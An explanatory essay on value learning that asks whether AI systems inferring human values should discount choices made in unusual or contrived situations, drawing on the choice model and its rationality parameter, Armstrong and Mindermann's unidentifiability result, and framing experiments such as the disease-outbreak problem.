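# Should value learners discount human choices made in unusual or contrived situations?

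## What does an AI learn from a human choice, and when is a situation unusual?

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Nobody knows how to write down human goals completely enough for a machine to pursue them safely, so researchers look for ways to infer those goals from what people do. A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, in order to act on it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined the term for agents that do not initially know the utility function they are supposed to maximise, and required their designers to supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function".

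Human choices are the obvious evidence of what people value, but the quality of that evidence varies. People choose when they are tired, when a salesman has worded the options, when a life depends on the answer, and when they are abroad and can't read the menu. Psychologists and dataset designers also deliberately create unusual situations and record what people choose in them. The designers of a value learner have to decide whether all these choices should count equally.

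### Two ways to learn from choices

A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes to represent what a person values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. This works for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for a robot that has to scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the result to recommend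 routes.

Some IRL research aims only to imitate people. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning human values well enough that an AI system can act on them better than humans could. This aim makes a wrong inference more harmful, because a system with someone's mistake in its reward function pursues that mistake as a goal, possibly very competently, while an imitator only repeats it about as often as the person did.

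Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots. People read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a sample pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person may have preferred it for its accuracy, its length or its cautious advice, and a single pick is not enough to tell which.

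Comparisons have practical advantages over demonstrations. They are easier to give, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. But comparisons also change where the situations come from. A driver on the way to work is in a situation from their own life, while an annotator looks at two answers that somebody else has put side by side, often to a question the annotator would never have asked.

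### The choice model and β

Both methods need a rule that connects what people value to what they pick, and for the most part they share one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration and a comparison as the same kind of act, a roughly sensible choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members. In a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done instead. For two options, A and B, the rule is

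P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. At β = 0 a person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit, the chance that they pick the better one approaches 1.

Before the rule was used in AI, economists knew it as the logit model and applied it to how people choose between ways of travelling around a city. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation, in which a person perceives each option's reward plus some random error and takes whichever option looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the result is exactly the formula above, with a high β corresponding to small errors.

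Suppose A is better than B by 1. With β = 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, but with β = 0.2 they pick it only 55% of the time, barely more often than a coin flip would.

β also determines how much a learner can conclude from one choice. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, and the person picks A. If the learner assumes β = 1, the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 73%. If it assumes β = 0.2, the probability rises only to 55%. A choice is weaker evidence when β is low, so at β = 0.2 the person would have to pick A five times to raise the probability to 73%.

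Weak evidence therefore adds up, and fifty choices of A at β = 0.2 would leave the learner almost certain that A is better. That conclusion is sound if people's errors are random and cancel out, but not if something about the situation pushed all fifty people the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the model for treating human departures from good choice as noise when many of them are systematic.

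The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. It multiplies that difference by β, so doubling every reward while halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. The absolute size of β therefore means little, but the ratio between the β a designer assigns to one group of choices and the β assigned to another is informative.

In practice, designers rarely assign more than one value of β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that β is typically a constant across annotators and comparisons, and many presentations of RLHF leave it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it at 1. Setting β too high causes problems when people make mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person picks the worse option,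 the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the earlier example, where A is better by 1, suppose the person mistakenly picks B. Under the true reward function, that choice has a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so at the higher value a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward function.

### What makes a situation unusual

A situation is unusual when it differs greatly from those in which the person normally makes choices. It can involve odd wording, extreme stakes or an unfamiliar environment.

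The wording of a choice can affect what people choose. A petrol station charges £50 for a tank of petrol in cash and £51 by card. Its sign can describe the difference as a £1 discount for cash or a £1 surcharge for cards. The prices are the same either way, but a driver who pays cash under one sign might well have paid by card under the other. The sign's wording is a frame, a feature of how options are presented that doesn't change the options themselves.

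A choice has extreme stakes when its consequences are unusually serious. Most people agree to a dangerous operation for a parent only once or twice in a lifetime, with no practice and no second attempt, whereas they have chosen lunch thousands of times. In an unfamiliar environment, the person's habits and background knowledge no longer fit, even if the stakes are trivial and the wording is plain. For example, a traveller on their first evening in a foreign city goes into a restaurant they would walk past at home, because it has photographs on the menu.

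Whether a situation is unusual depends on the person in it, and an unusual situation need not be contrived or extreme. A contrived situation is an unusual one that an experimenter or dataset designer has built on purpose, as when a researcher prints both versions of the petrol sign to see whether drivers respond differently. Many unusual situations arise without any design, as the parent's illness did. Contrivance helps a value learner because the researcher knows exactly what differed between the two signs, which is rarely possible in real life. But researchers tend to choose situations in which they expect people to make mistakes, so the share of strange choices in their records doesn't show how common such choices are in ordinary life. A situation that is extreme for one person can also be routine for another, such as a paramedic who makes decisions about survival every working day.

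A situation can also be unusual because it is absent from the learner's data. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx would strongly prefer not to have one there, but has never had occasion to show it. The preference is clear, but the learner has no record of it and must predict it from other things, such as a wish to stay healthy. Discounting doesn't help, because there is no choice to discount. Conversely, a dataset can contain thousands of judgements about a dilemma that none of the annotators has faced outside the annotation task. How often a situation appears in the data is therefore a poor test of whether it was unusual for the people who chose in it.

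### Four things to do with a suspect choice

Suppose 73% of drivers pay cash under the surcharge sign. A value learner estimating how much drivers prefer cash to card at these prices has four options.

| Treatment | What the learner does with the choice | In the choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | Counts it like any other | The usual β |
| Discount | Keeps it as evidence, with less weight | A lower β, or a smaller weight in the fit |
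| Discard | Gives it no weight | β = 0, or deletion |
| Model the distortion | Keeps it at full weight and subtracts an estimate of how the situation shifted it | The usual β, plus a term for the shift |

A learner that takes the choice at face value, with β = 1, infers from the 73% that cash is better by 1. Setting β = 0 discards the choice, because every reward function then predicts it equally well and the choice cannot favour any of them.

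Horter and colleagues discount comparisons that look biased by lowering β, and the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed something similar for choices in extreme situations. Discounting relies on other evidence. If the learner also has records from stations that post two prices, a handful of surcharge choices at β = 0.2 will move the estimate very little. If it has only the surcharge records, lowering β backfires. The formula then treats the drivers as less reliable, so it needs a larger difference in value to account for their choosing cash 73% of the time, and it estimates that cash is better by 5. Reducing each record's weight in the fit while leaving β unchanged avoids this.

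To model the distortion, the designer adds a term d to the reward difference, so the rule becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B) + d))). If a researcher has estimated that the word "surcharge" makes cash look better by 0.6, the 73% implies a real advantage of 0.4, and the learner should expect about 60% of drivers to pay cash under a neutral sign. Adding a single term is the simplest way to model a distortion. *Human irrationality* (2021) models particular failings by changing steps in a simulated person's calculation. Changing how heavily the future counts produces short-sighted behaviour, changing the person's beliefs about the effects of actions produces over-optimism, and distorting the reward itself produces loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains.

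Modelling the distortion extracts the most information from each choice but requires the most knowledge. Someone has to supply the 0.6 and decide that the sign's effect was a distortion in the first place. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an effect is a distortion. Drivers who resent surcharges, for example, might say their resentment is a good reason to pay cash.

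### Why a choice might deserve less weight

"People are unreliable in odd situations" covers at least three different complaints, and they call for different remedies.

The person may have misunderstood. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. If the learner already has good evidence that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. Discarding the choice would waste evidence, because once the learner knows that Ben misread the tin, the choice is just as informative and shows quite clearly that he wanted tuna.

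The person may also have had no view on the question. Survey researchers call an answer given in that case a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that annotators have to rate even material that gives them no basis for a preference. No correction can recover a preference that never existed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding these answers or giving them less weight.

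The remaining possibility is that the person's view does not carry over to other situations. It may be a constructed preference, which the person formed when asked, from whatever the question brought to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret such preferences cautiously but still count them as partial evidence, because they show which considerations a person responds to. A person can also sincerely hold a settled view that applies only in some situations. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an article based on an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, notes that people say they want healthy food when they are relaxed and demand greasy food when they are stressed.

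These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Repeating the question helps identify non-attitudes, which tend to change from one occasion to the next, and rewording it helps expose constructed preferences. Neither check detects a consistent misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the designers also had emotional support in mind, will give the same answers every time.

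Even in ordinary situations, it can be unclear whether a choice reflects a bias or a value. Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead, and asks whether the person is biased or values living for the moment.

When a person really holds a view, but only in certain situations, how much weight a learner should give it depends on how the learner will use it. For example, a system ordering dinner at the end of someone's terrible day should count their wish for greasy food in full, but a system planning a year of groceries should give that wish much less weight.

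## Can a learner separate mistakes from values by watching choices?

A person who makes an odd choice may want something odd, or may have made a mistake while pursuing something ordinary. To tell which, a value learner has to infer from behaviour both what the person wants and how those wants lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that leads from wants to choices the planner, which includes foresight, habit, forgetfulness and bias. They proved that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward function, which represents what the person wants. They also argued that the usual scientific remedy, a preference for simple explanations, doesn't help.

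### One behaviour, many explanations

A person's policy π is a list of what they would do in every situation. The planner p takes in their reward function R and produces this policy, so p(R) = π. A learner with unlimited observations would know π exactly, but it would still have to find p and R, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π.

Suppose Ruth eats at the canteen at work and picks the vegetable dish every day. At least three explanations fit all her choices.

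| Planner | Reward function | What it says about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She is never wrong |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She is always wrong |
| Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

Nobody who knows Ruth would take the last two rows seriously, but her lunches fit them as well as they fit the first. The stronger, general theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. Ruth's lunches are therefore compatible even with a strong desire for beef. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives.

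More awkwardly, every sensible account of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. If a friend accurately describes Ruth's tastes and lapses, a second account can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The predicted behaviour is the same, but in the second account Ruth wants the opposite of what she actually wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does on Ruth's behalf, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

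### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists routinely have many explanations that fit the same data, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

On this measure, no planner–reward pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy with hardly any extra code. The three pairs in the table are barely more complicated than the policy, since a programmer could start from a program for Ruth's behaviour and add a line such as "score 1 for whatever this program does". The silly accounts are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible account takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward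 function, so simplicity can't separate what Ruth wants from its opposite.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it contains facts that the policy does not. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to give the size of that error for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

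Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account of Ruth in a single character. That account would then be the simplest, but only because the inventor had built the answer into the language. Changing how simplicity is measured doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty for slow programs, the "wants nothing" account scores no worse than before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three rows of the table but allows other arbitrary pairs.

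### What a normative assumption adds

People infer what others want and when they make mistakes, and these inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These are normative assumptions, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumption that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by chance rules out the perverse planner, and the assumption that people want something rules out the empty reward function.

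Hardly anyone would object to either assumption, so the theorem is less alarming in practice than in theory. But such assumptions don't settle the disputed cases. The drivers who resent surcharges are roughly competent whether their resentment is a bias or a reason. A designer needs a much more specific assumption to decide which it is, and reasonable people will differ over it. Armstrong later proposed taking these more specific assumptions from people's own mental models of what they want.

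In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who could beat her only with four tens, has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Calling is sensible under both explanations, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

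An observer might be able to separate Alice's mistakes from her values by watching her play a hand of poker in which she knows Bob's cards. But this is a very unusual way to play, and the observer would have to assume that Alice has the same motives, and pursues them in the same way, as in an ordinary game.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed the "easy goal inference problem" to test whether more data could remove the need for assumptions. The learner gets unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

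Ordinary machine learning improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of Ruth would choose her lunch exactly as she does, including her lapses. To do better than Ruth, the system needs to know which parts of her behaviour to drop, and it can't learn that by predicting her choices more accurately. Christiano wrote that the model of error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He allowed that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving somewhere, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

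### What a strange menu can reveal

Suppose the learner knows Ruth's planner, which is the standard choice model with β = 1, and is unsure only about her reward function. Unusual choices are then very valuable.

The canteen always charges £3 more for meat. On Monday lentil stew costs £4 and beef stew £7, and on Tuesday vegetable curry costs £5 and chicken curry £8. The learner considers two possible reward functions for Ruth. In the first, she cares only about price, and each pound she spends lowers her reward by 1 unit. In the second, she cares only about avoiding meat, and eating it lowers her reward by 3 units. On every familiar menu, both functions give the vegetarian dish 3 more units of reward than the meat dish, and both predict that she will pick it 95% of the time. Because the predictions are identical, a learner that starts out thinking the two functions equally likely will still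 think so after watching a thousand lunches.

Then the kitchen makes a mistake with its orders and sells beef stew at £4 and lentil stew at £7. Ruth has a 95% chance of taking the beef if she cares about price, and a 95% chance of taking the lentils if she avoids meat. She takes the lentils, which raises the probability that she avoids meat from 50% to 95%. This is the only informative lunch, so a learner that discarded it as untypical would still be at 50%.

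Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same effect in mazes. An agent always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. It may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, on the way. An observer can't tell which is true from the original maze, but can find out by moving the walls. In one rebuilt maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows how the two rewards compare.

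They then asked how few environments a learner would need if it could design them freely and see what the agent would do in every state. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states through knockout tournaments, offering the agent direct choices between pairs of states and eliminating half of the candidates each time. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 21 environments are enough.

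No agent would meet environments like these in ordinary life. They are as contrived as any psychology experiment, but they are useful because each one distinguishes reward functions that would lead to the same behavior in ordinary life. Amin and Singh also ran a less powerful version, in which the learner could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. From a single maze, the best standard method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

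All of this assumes an agent that chooses optimally. Economists make a similar assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. They also report a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But people are likely to misjudge the consequences of their actions in an environment different enough to be informative.

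People may still be learning the consequences of their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that an agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can recover the agent's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. To learn how much better that action is than the others, the observer needs a specific assumption about how the agent makes mistakes, such as the standard choice model. Even then, the guarantee depends on how often the agent visits each state.

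A learner that has seen someone choose only among familiar options must guess what they would choose among unfamiliar ones. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how language models make such guesses. They showed each model a series of choices that a user had made between two AI assistants. In every example, the preferred assistant combined a moral value with a writing style. It might avoid harm and write formally, while the rejected one promoted justice and wrote informally. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked whether the user would pick the assistant that avoided harm but wrote informally or the one that promoted justice but wrote formally.

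Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as expected when every example fits both readings equally well. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

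The benchmark measures what a model assumes when the evidence supports competing explanations equally. It can't show that the models were wrong about the user, because the user never chose between the swapped assistants. Ashkinaze and colleagues also didn't show that people would do better with the same examples. The volunteers who checked the materials predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but they knew in advance which value the user held. A learner would have learned more from one real choice between the swapped assistants than from all 40 examples.

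### When the planner is unknown too

Return to Ruth and her £7 lentils. The learner took them as evidence that she avoids meat because it assumed that she had read the menu. Suppose instead that she may have been on autopilot, choosing whatever she would choose on a normal day. These are the chances that she takes the lentils on the strange menu:

| | Reads the menu | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
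| Minds the price | 5% | 95% |
| Avoids meat | 95% | 95% |

If the learner considers the two planners equally likely, Ruth's choice raises the probability that she avoids meat from 50% to only 66%. If it puts the chance of autopilot at 90%, the probability rises to only 52%. The learner can't work out how likely autopilot is from her familiar lunches, because on a normal day Ruth makes the same choices whether she is on autopilot or reading every word.

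Repetition doesn't help much either. If the kitchen makes the same mistake every week and Ruth takes the lentils every time, the learner becomes sure that she isn't a careful reader who minds the price, but it learns nothing more. If it starts with even odds on the planner, the probability it assigns to her avoiding meat never rises above 67%.

A different strange menu might test whether Ruth is ordering on autopilot. The server could read the prices aloud, which should make her notice them. If she still orders the lentils, the learner can drop the autopilot explanation, but only by assuming that she was listening and wasn't ashamed to change her order in front of the server. Each new situation rules out some planners, but the theorem guarantees that others will remain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than the one Amin and Singh removed, because observing the person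 in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve it.

They also give a version that bears directly on contrived situations. A person behaves one way normally and another way after seeing a manipulative advertisement. This behavior is equally consistent with a rational person whose wants change when the advertisement appears and with a person whose wants stay the same but whose planner breaks down. The dispute about whether to count people's choices in a framing experiment is over which of these two explanations applies.

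A similar tie arises when people are biased in how they learn. Someone with confirmation bias may pay more attention to good results than to bad ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that, to a passive observer, such a person looks the same as an unbiased person in an environment with a different scale. As a remedy, it explores having the system actively intervene instead of only watching.

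### Learning the errors along with the values

To make progress anyway, researchers have to assume something about the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, listed a few possible failings and had a program infer them together with the preferences. Their simulated people could hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. They could also be impatient in the way psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments are a month further off, the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the $110, because one more day hardly changes the divisor.

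The program observed people walking to lunch. In one scene, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. In another, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The program could explain these choices by supposing that both women prefer the café but only Beth foresaw the temptation. When one person chose doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once, the program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. The unusual detour was the key evidence for that preference, but a learner that assumed only random error treated it as noise and concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

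To check the program, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same scenes. Given evidence that the walker liked the café, 120 volunteers rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. In the scene with three lunches, 54% of 50 volunteers thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split and mainly shows that people don't just count choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's point also applies to this check, because volunteers who see Alice's doughnut as a lapse bring their own normative assumptions. If the program agrees with them, it has matched those assumptions, but this doesn't show that they are true.

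Listing people's failings requires already knowing what they are. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried instead to learn from data how a demonstrator plans. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some noisy, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. They then inferred the rewards and measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred ones.

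The learner needed some starting assumption. One version started with 7,000 examples that included the demonstrator's rewards. Another had no reward information and started with a network trained to plan optimally, which it then adjusted.

| What the learner assumed about the planner | Share of possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Learned it, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
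| Assumed random error around good choices | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Learned it, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates Christiano's argument. With no starting assumption, the system predicted a perfectly rational demonstrator's actions in new grids better than any alternative did, at 72% against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet it inferred almost nothing about why the demonstrator chose those actions.

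Learning the planner also hurt performance, because the neural network planned only approximately. With perfectly rational demonstrators, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with some rewards known. But the exact program's score fell to 8.7% when the demonstrators' actions were noisy. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning biases freely and building in the ones psychologists already know.

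Both of their successful versions assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar environments. They call this a strong assumption and expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. A model of Ruth's planning learned from her ordinary lunches may therefore not describe how she chooses from a menu that makes no sense. But a contrived situation can supply the examples with known rewards that the best version needed. An experimenter who pays people to reach a fixed target in an odd environment has a fair idea of what they want there, and can measure the mistakes that the oddness causes.

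### Which choices carry the most information

Easy, comfortable choices often give little evidence about values, even though they seem the safest to learn from. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, every government lets the traveller go, so the decision reveals nothing about any of them. If the traveller has some symptoms and there is no test, the decision depends on how the government weighs freedom of movement against public health.

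In their model, a person acts whenever the probability that action is needed reaches some threshold c. The threshold reflects how bad the person considers two mistakes, with weight c on acting needlessly and 1 − c on failing to act when needed. A doctor who treats patients for a heart attack whenever the chance of one is at least 20% has c = 0.2, and so regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment. The learner finds c by observing the probability at which the person starts to act.

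The number of decisions needed depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. To find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, Laidlaw and Russell's formula requires 74 decisions if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, it requires about 740. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough. Borderline cases need not be unusual, since an emergency doctor sees them every day. But a learner that keeps only clear-cut choices will learn almost nothing about trade-offs.

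The same paper shows how much a learner must know about a person's errors. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, a learner that knows this can recover c by the same formula. A learner that knows only that the doctor ignores some of the evidence can still recover c from more decisions, under some technical conditions. But a learner that knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as possible, and not what kind of mistake the doctor makes, can't recover c from any amount of data. The results also assume that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor maximises expected utility. Behavioural economists have given good reasons to doubt the second assumption.

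Mistakes can also reveal values. If Ruth sometimes takes the beef by mistake, she will do so less often the more she dislikes it, so her error rate shows how strong the preference is. If she were perfectly rational, she would always take the lentils, and her choices would not show whether she disliked beef slightly or intensely. *Human irrationality* tested this idea with simulated people whose failings the learner knew exactly. In small random decision problems, every failing tried except a form of loss aversion, when set to the right strength, let the learner infer rewards better than it could from a rational person.

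The clearest case involved a simulated driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. The learner gained 0.70 units, about half of the total, from a driver who planned only three steps ahead, because this short-sighted driver revealed a strong enough preference for speed by swinging off the road to overtake.

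These benefits disappear if the learner models the wrong failing. A learner that treated systematic error as random noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour. But an approximate model was often good enough. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted usually worked better than assuming random noise, even when the learner had the degree wrong.

### What follows for discounting

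How much a learner can infer from an unusual choice depends on how well it models human error. Ruth's choice of the £7 lentils raised the learner's confidence about her values to 95% when it had information that she had read the menu. Its confidence would have stayed at 50% if the information had been that she was choosing without paying attention.

When a learner doesn't know how Ruth handles strange menus, discounting her choices from them can still make it overconfident, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose it lowers β from 1 to 0.2 for any choice she makes from a strange menu. Her first plate of lentils then raises the probability that she avoids meat to 65%, almost the same as the 66% reached by the learner that gave autopilot an even chance. After ten such lunches, the discounting learner is 99.8% sure. The other is still at 67%, because the same doubt about how she handles strange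 menus applies to every lunch.

A designer who discounts choices because they share a suspected distortion therefore has to limit their combined weight as well as the weight of each one, or a large enough dataset will cancel the discount. Investigating the distortion would be better still. The learner could find out more by asking Ruth whether she noticed the prices than by watching her make the same mistake in the kitchen for another year.

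## Are framing effects mistakes, preferences, or neither?

A framing effect is a change in what people choose when someone describes the same options differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show whether the new description changed what people wanted or only how well they pursued it. But psychologists have varied the wording in controlled experiments for more than forty years, and their results make some explanations of particular framing effects much more plausible than others.

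### The disease-outbreak experiment

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

One group of 152 students chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved. The first would save 200 of 600 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain result. A separate group of 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance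 that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain result.

If 200 out of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two options, a sure programme and a gamble that would each save 200 people on average. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

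A value learner that takes these answers at face value gets contradictory results. With β = 1, the lives-saved answers imply that the sure programme is better by 0.94, and the deaths answers imply that the gamble is better by 1.27. Collecting more answers under both wordings would only increase the learner's confidence in both conclusions.

Later researchers have repeatedly found the effect, though usually at about half its original size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like this one. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in 1981. The Many Labs project, which pooled results from many laboratories whether or not they found an effect, found a standardised effect size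 of 0.60, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61. An effect of that size is equivalent to moving the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%. On the survey's scale, the 1981 result is about 1.05.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero, so each death counts as a loss.

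In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices about money that values a gain of x at x^0.88. Applied to lives, the curve values saving 200 people at 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 at 93, so it favours the sure programme. Losses have the same exponent, so 400 deaths count as a loss of 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as a loss of 186, which favours the gamble. Loss aversion doesn't cause this reversal, because it multiplies both losses by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

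### The case for a mistake

Prospect theory describes how people make choices, but a choice made that way could still be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to a view of two mountains, where the viewer's position can change which one looks taller without changing which one is. If people's preferences reverse between two equivalent descriptions, at least one of their answers must be mistaken.

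In one of their other problems, it is possible to say which answer was mistaken. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3% did the reverse. But the two decisions add up as follows:

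| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% |

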